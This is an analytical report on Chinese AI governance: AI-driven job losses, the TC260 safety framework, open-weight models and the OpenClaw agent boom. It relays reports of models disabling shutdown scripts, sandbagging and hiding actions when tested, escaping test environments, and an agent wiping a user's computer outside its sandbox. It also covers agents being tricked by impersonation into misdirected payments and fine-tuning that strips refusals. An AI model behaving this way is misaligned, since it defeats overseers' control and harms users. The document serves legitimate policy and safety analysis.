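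Estimates of how many jobs AI could take are rough. In 2020 Zhou Guangsu, Li Lixing and two other economists put the number at 278 million by 2049, or about 36 percent of Chinese employment at the time. They combined each occupation's theoretical chance of replacement with assumptions about how fast each industry would adopt AI. Changing those assumptions produced results from 201 to 333 million, and the study predates modern chatbots. Li and a colleague have since reviewed newer research (Li and Wang, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, 2026) and conclude that the effects depend on whether companies actually adopt the technology, which researchers need better ways to measure.

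Job advertisements are more current. PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* distinguishes two kinds of job. In the first, which makes up 22 percent of advertisements, AI takes over basic tasks and leaves people the specialised ones. In the second, which makes up 52 percent, AI does the complex part, so less skilled people can do the job. These shares come from the global summary in PwC's report on mainland China, so they may not be specific to China. They also describe how work is changing and don't show how many people will lose their jobs.

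Researchers at ShanghaiTech University studied hundreds of millions of Chinese job advertisements and found that AI was mostly rearranging the tasks within jobs, according to *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好”* (Zhu Yonghua, 2026), a commentary in Hunan's state media. Java programmers, for example, write less basic code, but their skill in designing systems and fixing breakdowns has become more valuable. The main pressure is on entry-level office jobs in data entry and routine communication, which pay 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month and where beginners used to learn their trade. However, advertisements show only what employers are looking for, and employers also hire less when the economy is weak.

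### Whether officials mention stability

Chinese leaders openly connect employment with stability. Speaking about jobs in general, Xi told a Politburo study session in May 2024 that employment is the most basic part of people's livelihood and bears on the country's lasting peace and stability (长治久安). The October 2026 Opinions start with the first part of this formula but omit the part about stability, and the term "social stability" does not appear in them.

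The Opinions do tell officials to bring AI job losses into the system for preventing mass unemployment, to prepare joint responses to "labour relations risks" and to report major matters to the Party leadership. The Opinions don't define "labour relations risks", but the term could well include strikes and collective disputes. Officials therefore probably fear unrest over AI layoffs in particular, though this is an inference.

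Other officials and experts are similarly indirect. In Yicai's *密切关注人工智能对就业影响* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency NDRC, called the replacement of workers a risk the public cares about, and promised early warning and a social security safety net. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily that the Opinions aim to prevent a huge short-term shock to the labour market (*防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击*, 2026). He argued that workers can adapt if change is gradual, and that the state can regulate its pace.

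### Slower deployment or accepted losses

One could read this record as evidence that the state will hold AI back to keep order. Regulators froze robotaxi permits twice in two years, courts have made it more expensive to replace people, and the Opinions urge caution in the industries that employ the most workers. Zhu takes the Opinions as a signal that China won't sacrifice jobs for unchecked growth of its AI industry.

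But there is stronger evidence that the state will accept lost jobs for the sake of growth. Both freezes ended within months, and the second had no stated connection with jobs. When Wang Ruomeng promised a safety net in November 2026, he also said the government would deepen the AI Plus programme, starting with dangerous, dirty and tiring work. The commentaries in state media agree. Zhu himself writes that employment-friendly development doesn't mean making AI slow down and wait for everyone. In China Youth Daily, Shen Wei (*减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能*, 2026) explains the caution over labour-intensive industries as a matter of order and timing, to keep the shocks from coming all at once.

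So far, the state seems willing to let AI replace workers as long as too many don't lose their jobs in the same place at once. It is prepared to pause for a few months when something goes visibly wrong. If a city used the new assessment to reject a profitable AI project because it would eliminate jobs, that would be good evidence for the first reading. But the Opinions were only seven weeks old in early December 2026, so there was not yet much of a record.

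These measures are also better suited to sudden losses than to slow ones. A regulator can freeze permits when taxi drivers petition, and a court can award compensation to a dismissed designer. But a company that stops hiring junior designers breaks no contract and needs no permit. The graduates it would have hired have nobody to sue, and they are less likely than Wuhan's taxi drivers to know one another.

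## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is an official list of AI risks, ranging from chatbots that invent facts to machines that try to take control from people. TC260, a standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. The committee put falling demand for labour on the list thirteen months before the State Council told officials to plan for AI layoffs.

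Companies helped draft the framework. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0, which China's computer emergency response centre helped to produce. For version 3.0, TC260 worked with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, and research institutes and firms, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The text is therefore roughly what regulators, state researchers and industry could all accept, which may explain why some of it is vague.

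### Three accounts of machines escaping control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among 26 risks. It classes loss of control as an "ethical risk" and places it just after a paragraph on how AI might upset the "traditional social order" by changing people's views on employment, fertility and education. The framework says AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

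The AI Safety Governance Framework proposed little to address the risk of AI escaping human control. It grouped this with other ethical risks, and its technical measures for the whole group were to filter data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and similar fields with emergency controls. An emergency control at a power station would not stop a model that was copying itself between rented servers.

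A year later, Version 2.0 listed almost the same feared behaviours, but its drafters were less confident about the timing. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes their view that sudden "leaps" in intelligence "cannot be excluded". Regulators rely on tests, which can reveal a dangerous ability as it develops slowly but could miss a leap that happens between tests. Version 2.0 also introduced a governance principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", and an appendix under which humans keep the final decision at critical stages.

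The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that learn by themselves and improve themselves recursively. Recursive improvement means that a system helps build a better system, which is then more useful for building the next one. The preface leaves open whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and describes this question as a matter for attention and vigilance.

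| Version | Timing of the danger | Place in the document | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Some time in the future | Last of the "ethical risks" | Emergency controls in key sectors |
| 2.0 (2025) | After a possible sudden leap in intelligence | New class of derivative risks, and a new principle | Final decision with humans, circuit breakers, "one-click control" |
| 3.0 (2026) | Self-accelerating trend already visible | All three classes of risk, and the same principle | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response |

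All three versions discuss human control in general and mostly do not specify whether the developer, the user or the state would lose it. The 2026 principle ends with a call to keep AI always under human control, which closely matches what Xi had said two months earlier. This call is weak evidence of what TC260's experts think, because they could hardly have left it out. The passage on self-acceleration is better evidence because it is specific and the drafters had more choice about including it.

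### What version 3.0 counts as a risk

The 2026 version sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks are flaws in the models, algorithms and training data, or in the chips and software that run them. Some of the 17 entries in this class are familiar engineering problems, such as invented answers, biased data and poor performance in unfamiliar conditions. Another is an accusation that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, so the framework puts foreign export bans in the same class of 安全 problem as invented answers.

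Application risks arise from the use of AI, and the framework now covers AI agents and robots under their own headings. An attacker might steal an agent's credentials, poison a tool it relies on or plant false information in its memory. A robot might misread a scene and hurt someone. The framework also describes how one machine's failure could spread through a group, such as warehouse machines, a drone swarm or connected vehicles. The hundred robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan would fit this entry fairly well, although the cars had all lost a connection and the failure had not spread from one to another.

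The same class covers AI's effect on cybersecurity. People with little training can now order an attack in plain language, and defences that look for known patterns may fail against attacks that keep changing. The framework also describes attacks that nobody orders, in which an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules to complete it and attacks another system along the way. According to the framework, a serious case could cause widespread incidents without warning.

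Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, with escape from human control as the extreme case. TC260 introduced this category in version 2.0, and the examples from that year come closest to the Party's concern with social stability. Jiang lists falling demand for labour, competition for electricity, land and water, emotional dependence on human-like products, and changing attitudes to work, childbirth and education. All of these could occur without a malfunction or criminal use.

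Loss of control now appears in all three classes of risk: as a flaw in a model, as an agent's unplanned attack and as a danger to humanity. Listing it among the inherent risks is probably the most practical change since 2024, because engineers can test a particular model for a flaw, which they can't do with an ethical worry about the distant future.

### Unexpected autonomous behaviour

TC260 calls this flaw "behaviour deviating from expectations". It says a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain permissions and resources that nobody gave it, get around safety measures, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities or refuse a user's instructions.

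A box beside the entry describes three kinds of case from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Still others exploited weaknesses in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems.

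Different people lose control in each case. If a user's shutdown order fails, the user has lost control of the model, and perhaps the developer has too. If a model hides its abilities, the developer can still switch it off but can no longer reliably judge whether to do so. If a model breaks into someone else's computers, the owner loses control of them to a model they never chose to use.

The framework concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to operate and interrupt AI, and also the validity of safety tests. The threat to testing affects the state directly because China's approval system for chatbots depends on asking a model questions and grading its answers. A model that behaves differently under test could pass while remaining unsafe. The box is weak evidence because it names no model, developer or date and relies on industry reports, with no test by TC260.

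### Grading an invented system

Regulators can't give every AI product the same attention, so TC260 grades risks mainly by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Higher grades call for stronger measures. The grading principles, set out in an appendix, first appeared in version 2.0 of the framework.

A hypothetical AI system for district heating in Harbin, where winter nights often fall below minus 20°C, serves one estate of 2,000 flats in its first winter. It suggests settings to an engineer, who turns the valves. The application is already sensitive because a failure in January could endanger elderly residents. But the system only gives advice and serves few people, so a trained engineer and a record of each suggestion might be enough of a safeguard.

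In the second winter, the heating company lets the system plan several days ahead and operate the valves itself. The place and the number of homes are the same, but the second factor has risen because the system can now act on a mistake before anyone has read it. The company should add temperature limits that the software can't change and a manual override that staff practise using.

In the third winter, the city extends the system to 900,000 homes. The software is no more capable than before, but one fault could now leave most of the city cold on the same night. That would endanger lives and, in the Party's terms, social stability. Outside testing and an emergency plan agreed with the city would be reasonable at this grade.

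The method works well for products like this one but is harder to apply to an experimental model inside a laboratory. Such a model may be more capable than anything on the market, but it has few users and isn't used in a sensitive setting. It would get a mild grade if officials averaged the three factors and a severe one if they went by the highest. Going by the highest makes more sense for a danger that depends mostly on what the model can do.

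Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 of the framework was "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters wanted each sector's regulator to adapt it, so a heating regulator, for example, would fill in the details for heating in Harbin. But no sector regulator is obviously responsible for a laboratory model.

### The countermeasures, and a switch that has to work

The framework matches each class of risk with technical countermeasures, then adds wider measures for government. It also has separate guidelines for developing models, building applications, operating them and using them. Some of the advice is ordinary good engineering. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists examples from version 2.0, such as being able to restore an earlier version of a model, checking outside tools for weaknesses before deployment,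 and logging what a system does.

For extreme situations involving loss of control, version 2.0 proposed circuit breakers, which cut a system off when it crosses a set limit, and "one-click control", which lets a person stop it with a single action. The box in version 3.0 shows how these could fail. If a model can edit its own shutdown script, the shutdown switch has to be somewhere the model can't reach, such as on a separate machine that cuts its power or network connection. Someone also has to notice in time that the switch is needed. The monitoring and early warning in the 2026 principle would help with that.

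TC260 also favours regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes. This approach suits a new kind of delivery robot much better than an AI system that might escape control, because that system's first mistake could be serious.

In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a testing system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks are of limited use without good tests, and in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails.

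### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these measures depend on a company running the model, which may not be the case with an open-weight model. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights on a Monday, and 40,000 people have downloaded them by Thursday, when a researcher discovers that an hour of extra training removes the model's refusals to write malware.

If the developer ran the model only on its own servers, it could fix the fault for everyone that evening, and the CAC could suspend the service if it didn't. With open weights, the developer can post a corrected file, but the 40,000 copies already downloaded stay as they are, and the people who want malware have the least reason to replace theirs. The CAC can punish the developer and have Chinese websites remove the file, but it can't patch downloaded copies, and it has no authority over those outside China.

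TC260 briefly notes that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that no global update can repair them. In the same entry, it criticises closed models because their developers set safety rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users can't adjust. The entry lists what can go wrong with each kind of model and does not appear to favour either.

Once people have downloaded an open model, only they control it. If it then begins to act outside the user's command, as in the box, nobody else can shut it off. A circuit breaker would have to be on the user's own machine, where the user could delete it.

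The size of the largest models limits the problem for now. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Even compressed to four bits each, these would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Anyone running the whole model needs something like a small data centre, which the authorities can find more easily than a laptop. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Chinese developers are concentrating on efficient models that people can adapt to many uses, and each gain in efficiency allows more capable models to run on cheaper machines.

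TC260's proposals have grown more specific. Version 1.0 has one entry on flaws that pass from a base model to models built on it. Version 2.0 contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, including the danger that criminals could train "malicious models". Its technical remedy is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and their criticism is fair, because an assessment may find a flaw in a released model but can't remove it from copies people already have.

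Version 3.0 calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem. It also prohibits certain acts in downloading and using open models, according to the presenter of a state television interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Putting duties on users makes sense when developers can't recall a model. But the Framework is a guideline without penalties, so it probably won't deter someone who intends to commit a crime with a model.

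The most useful time to act is before release. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai judged its model GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Such a delay gives testers a chance to find problems, but the weights still cannot be recalled once they are published.

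### Why China still backs open release

Official support for open source predates the current models. The 2021 five-year plan encouraged institutions to publish their source code to speed up scientific and technological development, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. The day after Kimi K3's release, Xi urged the audience at Shanghai's World AI Conference to take a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open source, The Wire China reported. He also warned about AI in the speech.

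Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 that officials did not consider open distribution of these models an unacceptable risk. It also explains that officials had something to gain, because DeepSeek's earlier success had shown that China was closer to the leading American companies than most people had thought, and people around the world had come to use Alibaba's Qwen models in their work. China also appears to share its best models, while American companies keep even their older ones closed.

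Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open release also benefits China strategically, by enlarging the market for Chinese AI chips and carrying Chinese technical standards into developing countries. If Beijing suddenly closed its models, it would damage its standing with the 28 other founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries.

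Companies are less united about open release. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist's writer that their research team preferred it because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Some Chinese companies may therefore close their models for commercial reasons, whatever regulators decide about safety.

Any change will most likely be partial. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs of "tiered governance" (分级管理), under which the rules would depend on a model's risk. Developers might still be free to publish a small translation model, while a model with strong hacking abilities would need tests or a delay before release. When China introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, described them as "not the end of open weight". Tiered rules would also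 at least partly answer the main objection to openness, since most downloads of most models harm nobody.

### From guidance to binding rules

The Framework is a technical document, and no company breaks the law by ignoring it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may still use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies, and that companies that follow it may win users' trust. A cautious company would treat that as a reason to comply, particularly if it also needs the CAC's approval for its chatbot.

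Some of its contents have turned into rules, but very unevenly:

| Idea | First appears in | What followed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and hidden labels on AI content | 1.0 | Labelling measures and a technical standard, September 2025 | Binding |
| Registration of AI above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity | 1.0 | Chatbot registration still depends on public reach and capacity to mobilise | None |
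| Grading by setting, intelligence and scale | 2.0 | TC260 began recruiting drafters for a formal standard ten days later | None from the call itself |
| Emotional dependence on human-like AI | 2.0 | Companion chatbot measures, July 2026 | Binding |
| Falling demand for labour | 2.0 | State Council Opinions, October 2026 | Instruction to officials |
| Loss of control | 1.0 | Tests in a state-backed benchmark, February 2026 | Voluntary |

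The table shows the order of events, but it is harder to prove that one caused another. China already required labels on some synthetic content in 2023, before the Framework existed. However, Sheehan and Singer trace the later labelling standards back to version 1.0 through the plan TC260 drew up to implement it. The companion measures came from the CAC, which also guided the Framework, so the measures and the Framework could both reflect a worry officials already had.

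The second row shows the most interesting failure. The present test is based on what the public might do with a service, so it misses a powerful model that the public never uses. A threshold based on the model's capacity would have brought it under supervision.

Progress on loss of control has mostly been in testing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the institute under the industry ministry that evaluates models, added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Standards may follow, as more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the first finished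 national standards on AI security, like their drafts, concentrated on current harms and gave less attention to new risks from the most advanced models.

### How observers read it

The most favourable reading of version 2.0 comes from someone close to the project, Wang Yingchun of the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in a commentary for the CAC's website. Wang called the new version a "major leap" in the logic of governance because its aim had moved from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control. Jiang reports Wang as saying that the Framework guards the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

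Wang's article appeared on the regulator's own site, where criticism of the regulator's document is unlikely, so its praise is weak evidence. Its list of aims is more informative. Wang lists social stability and human survival together and doesn't suggest that they could conflict, which fits the Party's view that its own security protects everyone else's. But they could conflict if a state that wanted to prevent panic kept quiet about a dangerous model that foreign laboratories needed to know about.

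Sheehan and Singer conclude that Version 2.0 was mainly a plan for Chinese officials and companies to use at home. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. But Version 2.0 also has an official English translation, calls for international cooperation, and came out a week before the UN General Assembly met, which suggests diplomacy aimed at foreigners.

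That argument still holds for version 3.0, which TC260 also released during cybersecurity week, but the foreign audience has probably become more important. The 2026 text names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for global rules, and it came out shortly before Xi was due to meet President Trump. A passage about self-improving AI could be both a sincere warning and preparation for those talks.

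More sceptical readers doubt that China's top leaders share the experts' worries. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* noted that Xi's speech in Shanghai contained his first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI, but found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. One hint that they might was Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks, since inherent risks include flaws in a model's design. TC260 uses nearly the same terms for two of its three classes of risk, so the Framework's vocabulary has apparently reached Xi's speechwriters. This is some evidence of influence, but it does not commit the government to any spending or ban.

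The order of priorities has stayed the same. In 2024 TC260's principles gave priority to the innovative development of AI, and in 2026 they still call it the "first priority" (第一要务), one page after the warning about self-acceleration. For catastrophic risks, the drafters propose only to study what rules countries might agree on. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. The 2026 version describes the danger much more concretely, but it contains no instruction for developers to stop training a model that shows the behaviour in the box.

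## AI agents: the OpenClaw boom and the May 2026 guidelines

By the time TC260 gave AI agents their own heading in September 2026, many people in China had installed an agent called OpenClaw, and quite a few had since deleted it. OpenClaw is a foreign open-source program that connects a language model to a computer's files, browser and other software, so that the model can carry out tasks as well as describe them. Its logo is a red lobster, and Chinese users called using it "raising lobsters", according to Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*.

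### Queues, subsidies and warnings

In early March 2026, a crowd formed outside Tencent's building in Shenzhen, where the company's engineers were installing OpenClaw on people's computers. Jiemian News reported hundreds of developers, while China Economic Weekly's *“全民养虾”退潮！* (2026) reported a queue of nearly a thousand people. The press mostly judged OpenClaw's popularity by such queues, and there seems to be no reliable national count of users.

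Chinese companies released their own versions of OpenClaw within weeks. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) lists Tencent's WorkBuddy for desktops and QClaw for phones, and Alibaba's Wukong. Fortune (2026) adds MaxClaw from MiniMax and Kimi Claw from Moonshot. Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* points out that several of the big companies replaced the foreign model with a state-approved Chinese one and kept the data in China. These changes dealt with the model's output and the location of the data, which regulators already knew how to check, but not with the agent's actions.

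Local governments also offered funding and other support. On 9 March the Longgang district of Shenzhen proposed up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for companies that contribute key code or build industrial "skills" for OpenClaw, according to Yicai's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. Five days later it held an "OpenClaw conference" with free installation. According to Sinolytics' *China's OpenClaw push*, Longgang and a zone in Hefei each offered up to 10 million yuan, in Longgang's case as equity financing. Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses close to manufacturing, and Changshu helped with training and access to government datasets.

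Central agencies were issuing warnings at the same time. China's National Vulnerability Database, which collects reports of software flaws, warned that badly configured installations were risky. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* says government agencies and state-owned companies had reportedly been warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices, though there was no unified central policy yet. Claw Times, an anonymous website, reports that state-owned banks banned staff from using OpenClaw and that researchers found about 23,000 Chinese installations exposed to the open internet, but both claims are weak without a better source.

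The objection was evidently to running this program on those machines, not to government use of agents in general. Shenzhen's Futian district has its own agent, the "Government Lobster", which runs on the government's external network under existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

OpenClaw was free to install but expensive to run, because even a simple task takes many calls to a model, and it often got stuck on long tasks. Its security problem was more basic, because the agent needs permission to read the screen, open files and run code to be useful. China Economic Weekly reports that the add-ons OpenClaw fetched from outside often contained malicious scripts. By June people were posting about having deleted it from their computers, but demand for agents continued. ByteDance's Doubao could already order and pay for goods, and Tencent announced on 4 June that WeChat,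 which has 1.4 billion users, would develop agent-based assistants with phone makers.

### Why a filter misses the harm

Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, told a computing conference about a student who asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for risky experiments. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and erased everything on it. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports the story without saying which agent it was or how the student had set up the sandbox, so it doesn't show how common such accidents are. A chatbot filter would have missed this one, because the student's request was legitimate, the agent produced no forbidden sentence, and the damage came from running an ordinary command in the wrong place. The user lost control of the agent, and neither the developer nor the state was involved until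 it was over.

Registration is a check on a product before release, but an agent can change a great deal afterwards without becoming a different product. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, describes a hypothetical agent that can only read email in the morning, gains a tool for sending it in the afternoon, and has access to a company database the next day and a payment service the next week, all under the same name and with the same model. Software also handles very different actions in much the same way, so opening a weather page and paying a supplier 5 million yuan may both appear as a single "tool call".

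Checking each action separately is also not enough. An agent allowed to read documents, summarise them and send email can send a confidential contract to a competitor using only those permissions. Somebody has to check the whole sequence of actions and who asked for it.

Training the model to behave well helps, but Wei Tao, chief technology security officer at Ant Group, describes agents as clever yet naive and very easy to mislead. He also points out that they take instructions in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, so it is hard to say exactly what they are authorized to do. For example, "Sort out my inbox" might or might not include deleting emails.

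### What regulators asked for in May

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the planning agency NDRC and the industry ministry MIIT issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents* (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates all 38 points. A CAC official said in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控).

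The best-known clause calls for the development of tools that would strengthen the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour. It comes under technical foundations, in a point about improving the tools for building agents. In the Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside a translation, the sentence has no subject, so it does not specify who should develop them. The clause reads more like a research goal than an enforceable duty on companies, although the Reuters overview in The Straits Times describes the ability as something the guidelines require of developers.

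The four verbs are still a sensible division of the work. Someone must notice that an agent is misbehaving, step in, stop the action and then repair the damage. A chatbot provider can manage with the first three, since repair usually means correcting an answer, but an agent may have moved money or deleted files.

Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make once the user has authorised them, and decisions it may make by itself. Even for the last group, users must keep the right to know and the final say, and an agent must not exceed its authorisation. The regulators did not draw these boundaries, leaving it open whether buying a train ticket needs approval. They also did not specify whether the final say means a veto beforehand or only a right to complain afterwards.

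Point 8 lists "loss of operational control" alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. The text doesn't specify who would lose control, but the other items in the list suggest a user or operator whose system no longer follows commands. That is a much smaller event than the seizure of power that TC260 has described since 2024.

Point 11 sorts agents by where they are used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses to allow, and can impose filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and everyday entertainment, the regulators prefer companies to assess themselves, report information and follow platform rules. Another point supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Including media fits the Party's idea of security, which covers more than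 physical harm.

The Opinions have little legal force. Like the October text on AI and jobs, they are policy instructions, but three departments issued them, whereas the State Council's General Office issued the October text. They contain no penalties and no effective date. Filing or recall must follow "laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a company that ignored the Opinions would face legal consequences only if it also broke one of those.

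### A plan to promote what it restrains

Only ten of the 38 points are in the security section. Another 19 each describe a field where officials want more agents, from power grids and farming to courts and bidding for contracts. The remaining nine cover technical foundations and building an industry, including "agent software stores", open-source projects and access to data. The State Council's AI Plus plan had already set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027. Chongqing's AI development plan of July 2026 aims for over 90 percent by 2030. Such targets give local officials a clearer reason to install agents than to be careful with them.

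Some of the 19 fields directly concern public order. The regulators want agents to spot abnormal behaviour and threats to public safety, and to moderate content and guide public opinion online. So the state hopes to use agents against disorder, even as it fears they could cause it. If an agent misjudged which posts were dangerous and no one noticed, the censors would lose some control over their own work.

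Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way" and reports that many Chinese experts find the more frightening scenarios unrealistic. They think an agent can escape control only if someone gives it unlimited resources and permissions, since people can cap its computing power and credit, restrict its access and switch it off.

This argument is right about a well-run bank, where the limits are outside the agent and someone checks them, but it is weaker for people at home, who tend to grant whatever permissions the program requests. It also assumes that the limits hold, but the student in Xu's story thought there was a sandbox. By September TC260 was less relaxed, and its principle on preventing loss of control now begins with agents and names their "behaviour out of control" as a prominent risk.

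### The agent that paid the wrong landlord

Appendix 2 of version 3.0 of TC260's Framework is a nine-page "agentic AI risk management framework", three times as long as the appendix on grading risks. 虎嗅网 describes the Framework as covering an agent's whole life cycle, from design and deployment through instructions, planning, tool calls, memory and output to retirement. The May guidelines cover many of the same topics, but mainly as subjects for research. The stage-by-stage approach is more useful to engineers, who can consider what could go wrong at each stage. Even retirement matters, because someone could misuse a retired agent's payment credentials if they still work.

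In a hypothetical case, a woman in Chengdu shares a flat with two friends, and each of them pays the landlord 1,800 yuan a month. An agent on her phone is allowed to pay household bills of up to 3,000 yuan each and send messages to her contacts. One evening a stranger posing as the landlord writes that he has changed banks. The agent saves the new account number, pays her rent to that account, and tells her flatmates to do the same. They do, and by morning the three have lost 5,400 yuan.

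The agent had permission for every step. Its model could have passed all the tests for chatbot registration, because a polite message about rent contains nothing illegal. The Framework's main text sorts agent risks into four kinds, which do help to find where things went wrong:

| Kind of risk | What went wrong | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent took a stranger for the landlord | Verifying the sender through a known number |
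| Reasoning and planning | It treated "pay the bills" as permission to change who receives the money | Making a new payee a decision for the user alone |
| Tools | The payment tool accepted any account number | A list of approved accounts that the agent can't edit |
| Memory | It stored the false number for next month | A record of changes, and a way to undo them |

The four verbs from the May guidelines apply in order. A monitor discovers that the rent is going to a new account for the first time in two years. It intervenes by asking the woman, and blocks the payment until she replies. If the monitor fails to block the payment, recovery means asking the bank to return the money, deleting the false number and warning the flatmates. The bank may be too late, and nobody can unsend a message that two people have already acted on, so her final say is most useful before the payment.

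If she had to approve everything, the agent would save her little work. 虎嗅网 warns that people in that position learn to click "allow" without reading, and suggests requiring human approval only for serious actions, such as payments above 50,000 yuan. That rule would not have helped here, but requiring approval for new payees would have, and she would have had to answer perhaps one question a year.

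An agent that pays rent would probably get the lighter treatment, under which the company assesses itself. The May guidelines list bill payment under consumer devices, next to shopping and navigation, and their point on financial services is about banks detecting fraud and bad loans. The tier isn't obvious, though, because paying rent sounds like finance, where one would expect filing and testing.

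If the same scam message fooled the same AI agent on 50,000 phones on the day rent is due, 50,000 tenants would have the same grievance against the same company. A single fraud is a matter for the local police, but a product fault that harmed so many people at once would become a question of social stability. The guidelines repeatedly use the phrase "systemic risks", which could cover such an event.

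### What companies have built so far

With so little to enforce, compliance has mostly meant building controls and writing standards. Alibaba Cloud sells a service that checks each request an agent sends to an outside tool. According to 虎嗅网, a gateway checks the requester's identity, the action, the resource and the circumstances, then applies the customer's rules. The agent can request an action but can't approve it. This is the right place for a control because the gateway doesn't rely on the model's claims, so a misled model can't use them to get a request approved. The control still depends on the customer having written good rules.

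In June, Xinhuanet, the website of the news agency Xinhua, published a security guide for assistant agents with the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other organisations. Xinhua's report on the guide describes five levels, from basic protection to defence against advanced and persistent attackers. Risky operations need human review, as does every operation involving money in financial services. Agents in government must also pass an ideological security review.

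The guide is voluntary, and its publisher has a commercial interest in the advice. Its compilers recommend building authoritative knowledge sources into assistants to keep their content safe, and Xinhua's report presents the agency's own news archive as one such source.

Official bodies have worked on how agents identify and reach one another. On 22 May regulators approved eight technical guidance documents on connecting agents, according to Han Kun's list of new rules for that month. In September CNNIC, which runs China's .cn domain names, opened a platform that gives agents verifiable identities, which a bank can use to check which agent is calling but not whether it should be allowed to pay.

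All this shows that companies and institutes are taking the subject seriously, but it is poor evidence of how ordinary agents behave. A company can sell banks an excellent gateway while its consumer app requests every permission on the phone. Xiao Yajun, who helps run cybersecurity at Huawei, told the conference that keeping agents within their limits in practice was still the biggest challenge.

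### Liability, testing and agents that hire agents

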